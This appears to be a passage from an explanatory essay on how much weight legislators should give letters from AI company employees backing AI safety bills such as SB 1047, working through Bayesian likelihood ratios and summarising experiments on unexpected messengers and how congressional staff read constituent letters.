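Suppose the chance of such a letter is 60 percent if the claims are right and 20 percent if they are wrong. If the claims are right in 30 of 100 hypothetical cases, 18 of those 30 produce a letter, and so do 14 of the other 70. The claims are therefore right in 18 of the 32 cases with a letter, or about 56 percent.

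If the organisers instead approached only people who were already worried, those people would probably sign either way. Their chances of signing might be 90 and 75 percent, a ratio of 1.2, so the legislator's estimate should rise only to about 34 percent. The letter could have the same text and number of names in both cases.

The same method works for a company's position.

| What the legislator learns | Chance if the claims are right | Chance if they are wrong | Ratio | Her new estimate |
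|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff from across the companies sign a letter | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| Staff who were already worried sign a letter | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| A company that dislikes regulation opposes the bill | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |
| The same company endorses the bill | 20% | 5% | 4 | 63% |

The company's opposition barely changes her estimate because she expected it, while its endorsement more than doubles it. This is Calvert's argument in numbers.

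She should not apply the ratio again for every name on the list, because friends who pass a petition around a safety team do not sign independently. Ten independent signatures, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise her estimate from 30 to about 73 percent, but among friends the tenth name may add almost nothing to the first nine.

A better estimate of the risk does not settle how a legislator should vote. One who thinks the harm would be enormous and the bill's burdens small might support it at a 30 percent risk, while another might accept an estimate of 56 percent and still think, as Newsom did, that the bill covered the wrong models.

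### What would raise or lower the ratio for real letters

The most useful missing fact about the September 2024 statement is who was invited to sign. If its organisers had asked everyone at Google DeepMind and published the response rate, a legislator could have estimated how unusual the signers were. Signatures from engineers with no previous interest in AI safety, or from known sceptics of regulation, would be stronger evidence for the bill than many signatures from one safety team.

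A signature should have a higher ratio when it contradicts the signer's employer than when it agrees. The wide range of staff who signed the July 2026 letter should raise its ratio, while the endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI should lower it.

A bill's effect on an employee's shares adds less to the risk of publicly supporting it than it seems to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer owns $1 million of stock, that a bill would cut its value by 2 percent, and that her signature makes the bill one-tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass. Her expected loss from signing is then $20. She would lose far more if her company dismissed her before her remaining shares vested. Signing may also bring benefits, such as admiration from colleagues or a job offer from a safety group, which make it a weaker signal.

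The ratio also depends on the claim, and should be higher for the employees' statement that testing was feasible than for their view of the bill as a whole. Letters from insiders who wanted the bill vetoed are evidence against it, though they raise the same questions about recruitment.

In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed and surveyed congressional staff and found that offices ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as responding to mail. Other legislators learn less from support that a bill's author asked for than from unprompted support, because the author presumably knew whom to ask.

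### Early experiments on unexpected speakers

Psychologists began testing these ideas with students and other members of the public. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a respected official. The criminal persuaded readers when he argued for tougher courts, against his own interest, but not when he argued for more lenient ones.

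Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tried to explain such results in 1978. Wood (1978) describes their experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main industry was polluting a river. A candidate for mayor gave a speech calling for an immediate clean-up, at some financial risk to the company. Some participants learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests, and others with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

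The candidate was more persuasive when he took a position people would not expect from his background or audience. If his position matched his background, participants thought he was sincere but believed his experience had distorted his view of the issue (a "knowledge bias"). If it matched his audience's wishes, they thought he was saying what people wanted to hear (a "reporting bias").

An AI company employee who publicly defies her employer gives a legislator good reason to rule out a reporting bias in the company's favour. Her defiance does not rule out a knowledge bias if she has spent years among colleagues who expect a catastrophe. Critics who noted some signers' links to effective altruism were in effect alleging a knowledge bias, which the signers' courage did not disprove.

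The participants in the 1978 experiment began with neutral opinions. Wood suspected that the effect would disappear when a speaker took a position far from the listener's own, because the listener would assume bias no matter who was speaking. If she was right, dissenting employees would have more influence on undecided legislators than on firm opponents.

Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) wrote that research had consistently found that people consider speakers who take unexpected positions more trustworthy and their messages more valid. But Wood noted that some early experimenters had not found the predicted effect, and that few had measured what listeners expected the speaker to say. In one 1968 study, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom listeners had no expectations.

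### Correcting a rumour about health reform

The political scientist Adam Berinsky ran a more realistic test in 2010, using a rumour that President Obama's health reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. He reports in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) that he surveyed 1,701 American adults online and randomly assigned them to read one of four news stories or none. One story contained only the rumour. Another added a correction quoting the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. The other two included that correction and a denial by either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman. The senator was the unexpected messenger because his party had opposed the reform.

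The table shows the percentage of people who rejected the rumour. Berinsky focused on the roughly 55 percent of participants who passed two attention checks, and he questioned many of them again about a week later.

| Story | Everyone | Attentive readers | Attentive readers questioned again after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
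| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 54% | 60% | 53% |

Among attentive readers, the Republican's denial worked best for both Democrats and Republicans, so Democrats were not simply following their own party. Readers in a separate test thought the two politicians' quotations equally strong, so the wording probably did not cause the difference.

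The evidence that the Republican's correction worked better than others is modest. In the whole sample, it did no better than a correction from the medical and retirement groups alone. Among attentive readers, it did nine points better than the Democrat's, but in a sample this size the difference could be due to chance. The Republican was also only partly arguing against his own interests, because he had helped draft the provisions that the rumour distorted.

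A week later the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a summary of the research, concludes that most of the benefit of an unlikely messenger disappears within a week, while the harm from repeating a rumour persists. Newsom decided on SB 1047 more than a week after the employees' statement, but supporters could remind him of it in the meantime, whereas Berinsky's readers saw their article only once.

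The messenger also affected opinions of the policy. Among attentive readers, 48 percent of those who read the Republican's denial supported the health reform, compared with 37 percent of those who read the Democrat's. An expected ally can apparently do harm, so a campaign has reason to let employees speak for themselves. But Berinsky tested a false claim about what a law contained. Nobody can look up whether a future AI model will help someone make a weapon, so an unexpected messenger may have more influence on that question, or listeners may keep their existing views.

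### How congressional staff read letters from employees

The most relevant experiment involved people who advise lawmakers. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior staff from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. They asked each person to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied whether the writers were employees of a large local company, ordinary constituents or members of a non-profit citizens' group. The number of letters, their wording and their position on the bill also varied.

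| Writers | Staff who thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions |
|---|---|
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
| Ordinary constituents | 34% |
| Members of a citizens' group | 29% |

The differences were large and statistically significant, even though each group had only 17 to 36 people. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance, and fewer than one in ten of the people they approached took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Staff were also somewhat more inclined to mention employees' letters to their boss than ordinary constituents' letters, and to consider them when giving advice, but these differences could easily have arisen by chance.

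This result would be encouraging for AI company employees if congressional staff had been judging expertise. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues suggested that staff may think employees know more about policies that affect their firms, but did not test that explanation. They did find that staff from areas with high unemployment were more likely to treat employees' letters as representative, which suggests that staff were thinking about local jobs. The SB 1047 signers' employers claimed to speak for the workforce on that subject.

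The congressional staff in the experiment also were not told whether the employees agreed with their company. The researchers were interested in businesses that recruit workers to write to Congress, and many staff probably pictured such a campaign. Staff might find a letter from employees who contradict their company more honest, or they might dismiss the writers as an unrepresentative faction. They would be unlikely to see any Google DeepMind signers in London as constituents.

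The same survey also tested how staff respond to campaign donors. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or a union representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their boss's campaign. Staff could answer honestly because they didn't have to say which items applied. The first half averaged 2.84 items and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent of staff had changed their thinking after talking to a donor group. The estimate is imprecise, and talking to a donor differs from reading a letter, so the two results do not show which has more influence. AI companies' executives and investors can write letters and also talk to staff as donors.

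A direct test would be to send legislative staff the same letter supporting a safety bill and randomly vary whether the signers were academics, employees of a company that supported the bill, or employees of a company that opposed it. Half the staff would also see the opposing company's reply. If the opposing company's employees persuaded staff no more than the academics did, defying their employer would not have made the letter more persuasive.
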